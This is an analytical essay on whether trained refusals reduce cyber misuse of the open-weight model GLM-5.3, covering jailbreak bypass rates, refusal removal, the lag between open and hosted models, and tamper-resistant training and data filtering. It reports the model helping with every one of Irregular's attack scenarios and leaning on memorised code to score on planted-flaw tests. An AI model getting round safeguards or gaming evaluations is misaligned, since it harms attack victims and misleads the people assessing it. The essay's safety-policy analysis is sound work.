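Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to see open-weight models as reckless. But testers with no rival model to sell, including CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, support Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3's abilities. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the Japanese institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. The bypass rates have less support because they come from Anthropic alone. Anyone with the hardware can download the weights and try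 to reproduce the rates, though, which outsiders can't do with most companies' claims about hosted models.

The comparison with Claude needs the same caution as CAISI's biology results, because Anthropic compared its own models behind their full safeguards with GLM-5.3, which people can run without any. When Anthropic removed the cyber classifiers from Mythos 5, the model's refusals did very little to stop it from writing Firefox exploits. Anthropic has good evidence that its service is harder to misuse than GLM-5.3, but not that it trains its models to refuse more robustly.

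CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well, while Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. The two teams probably used different methods, and CAISI's result came from requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai's safeguards got worse.

Irregular's tests suggest that many attackers wouldn't need to bypass a model's refusals. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular gave the officially released model 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Z.ai had designed its safeguards to allow authorised security testing, so the model may have taken the scenarios for authorised tests. If so, the training worked as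 Z.ai intended, but an attacker who claimed to be a tester would still have got the model's help.

Irregular also examined successful runs from a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of those runs, the model relied partly on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what has changed. That wouldn't help with unfamiliar software, so the model's scores on tests like CyberGym that use public code might overstate its skill.

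Removing GLM-5.3's refusals may add little to its hacking risk, because the unmodified model already does most of what an attacker would ask. The argument that refusals are worthless because people can remove them applies better to biology, where models refuse more often.

### The months before an open-weight model catches up

A hosted model's refusals keep an ability from people only while they can't get it elsewhere, so the value of those refusals depends on how far behind open-weight models are. UK AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as hosted models released about four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, it got about as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from the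 first nine months of 2025.

Other measurements give similar gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds GLM-5.3 comparable to the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a gap of about eight months in general ability for another Chinese model. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed or widened during 2026. The institute also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances hosted models made in April.

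A single new model can quickly change how much of a threat open-weight models seem to pose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench. According to The Batch, K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best hosted models did so in 20 on average with their safeguards off. The Batch took this as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3, announced the following month, scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own test.

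If the gap is about six months, a hosted model's refusals and classifiers can keep a new ability from most attackers for roughly that long. Z.ai's delay extended this period by about two weeks, or 8%. Refusals trained into GLM-5.3 itself could have extended it further only if they had kept working after release.

Cost matters as well as ability. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it most resembled. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 instead of 11 with those Claude models, and nobody would be watching the GLM-5.2 attempts for suspicious activity.

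### No attack publicly traced to GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, replied to the warnings about GLM-5.3 in October that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. This is a reasonable objection to claims that the release would quickly lead to disaster, because if the model is so capable and so poorly protected, one might expect to have seen the damage by now.

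How much Lambert's observation shows depends on how likely investigators would have been to trace an attack to the model. The weights had been public for at most about two months, and investigations can take longer. Someone who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and a finished exploit may not reveal which model wrote it. Victims may also keep quiet. Suppose investigators publicly trace 10% of serious attacks to a particular model within two months. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 in five such attacks, there would be a 59% chance that nobody had traced any of them (0.9^5). If they had used it in 40, the chance would be about 1.5%. The observation is therefore good evidence against a large wave of attacks but weak evidence against a few.

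Known cases of misuse also come disproportionately from hosted models, because their developers keep records and publish reports. Anthropic, for example, can describe the people it has banned, but nobody can write the same report about GLM-5.3, whose weights are public.

Other signs also suggest that attackers were making limited use of such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were often poor and that a lack of skill still limited misuse. That was before GLM-5.3, which builds exploits much better. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that some attackers had started to automate their work with freely available tools, but not that they used open weights, because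 an open-source agent can run on a hosted model.

Even if there had been no attacks, that wouldn't show that refusals had prevented them. Attackers might have been slow to adopt the model or satisfied with older tools. Defenders might also have fixed the flaws in time, perhaps with the same model, as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Refusals are one of the less likely explanations, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Lambert's point is relevant to how dangerous the release was, but it gives an assessor little reason to credit the model's refusals.

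### Protections meant to survive release

A developer that wants to publish weights safely needs safeguards that are harder to undo than refusals. Researchers have mainly tried to make safeguards resist further training or to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who tries to train the safeguards away, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its version withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested this defence and another, and found that small changes to the attack could make them fail.

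The main evidence for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by UK AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on the kind of text the researchers had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

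Filtering held up much better than refusals do, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A misuser who has the right documents, or connects the model to a search tool, may recover part of what the filter removed. The models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, and nobody has publicly shown how well filtering works at that size.

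Filters also make mistakes when picking out dangerous text from enormous amounts of ordinary text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of those mistakes. They trained a small model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in one part of the weights, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a method that tries to make a finished model forget. The subject was biology as covered by Wikipedia, so this early test doesn't show that the approach would stop a weapons project.

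| Protection | What it changes | Main weakness after release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether the model gives help it could give | One person can remove it and share the copy |
| Tamper-resistant training | How hard the safeguards are to train away | New kinds of attack can defeat it |
| Data filtering | What the model knows | People can supply the missing material |

Filtering looks less promising for cybersecurity. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through later training, in which the model was rewarded for completing coding and security tasks. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled. The Batch reports that Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding flaws but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented this gain, because the ability came mostly from practice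 in later training.

A developer could leave such practice out, but the model would then be somewhat less useful for programming and defence. Other people could still add the practice later if they had suitable tasks and a lot of computing power. Filtering the training data probably offers more lasting protection in biology, where a model depends more on what it has read and can't practise laboratory work on a server. An assessor could give filtering credit there if outsiders had tried hard to restore the missing knowledge and failed.

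### Measuring who gives up

Estimates of how much refusals reduce the misuse of open-weight models rest mostly on guesses about how many people give up when a model refuses. Researchers could measure this by recruiting several hundred people without special skills and asking them to complete harmless tasks worded so that the unaltered model refuses them. Participants would have a week and could use anything they found online. Refusals would deserve little credit even against casual misusers if 90% of participants got the help anyway, but a good deal if only 20% did. Paid participants may try harder than someone acting on a whim, so the result would probably understate how many casual misusers give up.

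Hosting companies already have relevant data. They could report how often users reword their request, leave, or switch to a stripped model after an unaltered model refuses. They could also say whether they host stripped models at all. If almost all use of stripped models were on private hardware, hosting companies' rules would be doing some good, and governments would have a reason to encourage them.

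Investigators of serious attacks would need to record which model the attacker used and whether anyone had altered it. Suppose they identified 50 attacks involving open-weight models over two years. If 45 of the attackers had used ordinary copies, the refusals would have failed without anyone needing to remove them. If 45 had used copies with the refusals removed, the refusals would at least have been strong enough to make attackers look for an altered version. The time between the model's release and the appearance of each altered copy would then matter. A one-day delay would give almost no protection, while a six-month delay would give about as much as the present gap between hosted and open-weight models.

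Developers could time how long alternatives to refusal training hold up in the same way. For example, a developer could train a full-sized model on filtered data, give outside teams the weights and a budget of perhaps $1 million, and pay them if they restored the missing ability. If several capable teams failed over a year, even with search tools and documents to supply what the model lacked, that would make a much stronger case for releasing the weights than the model's refusals could.
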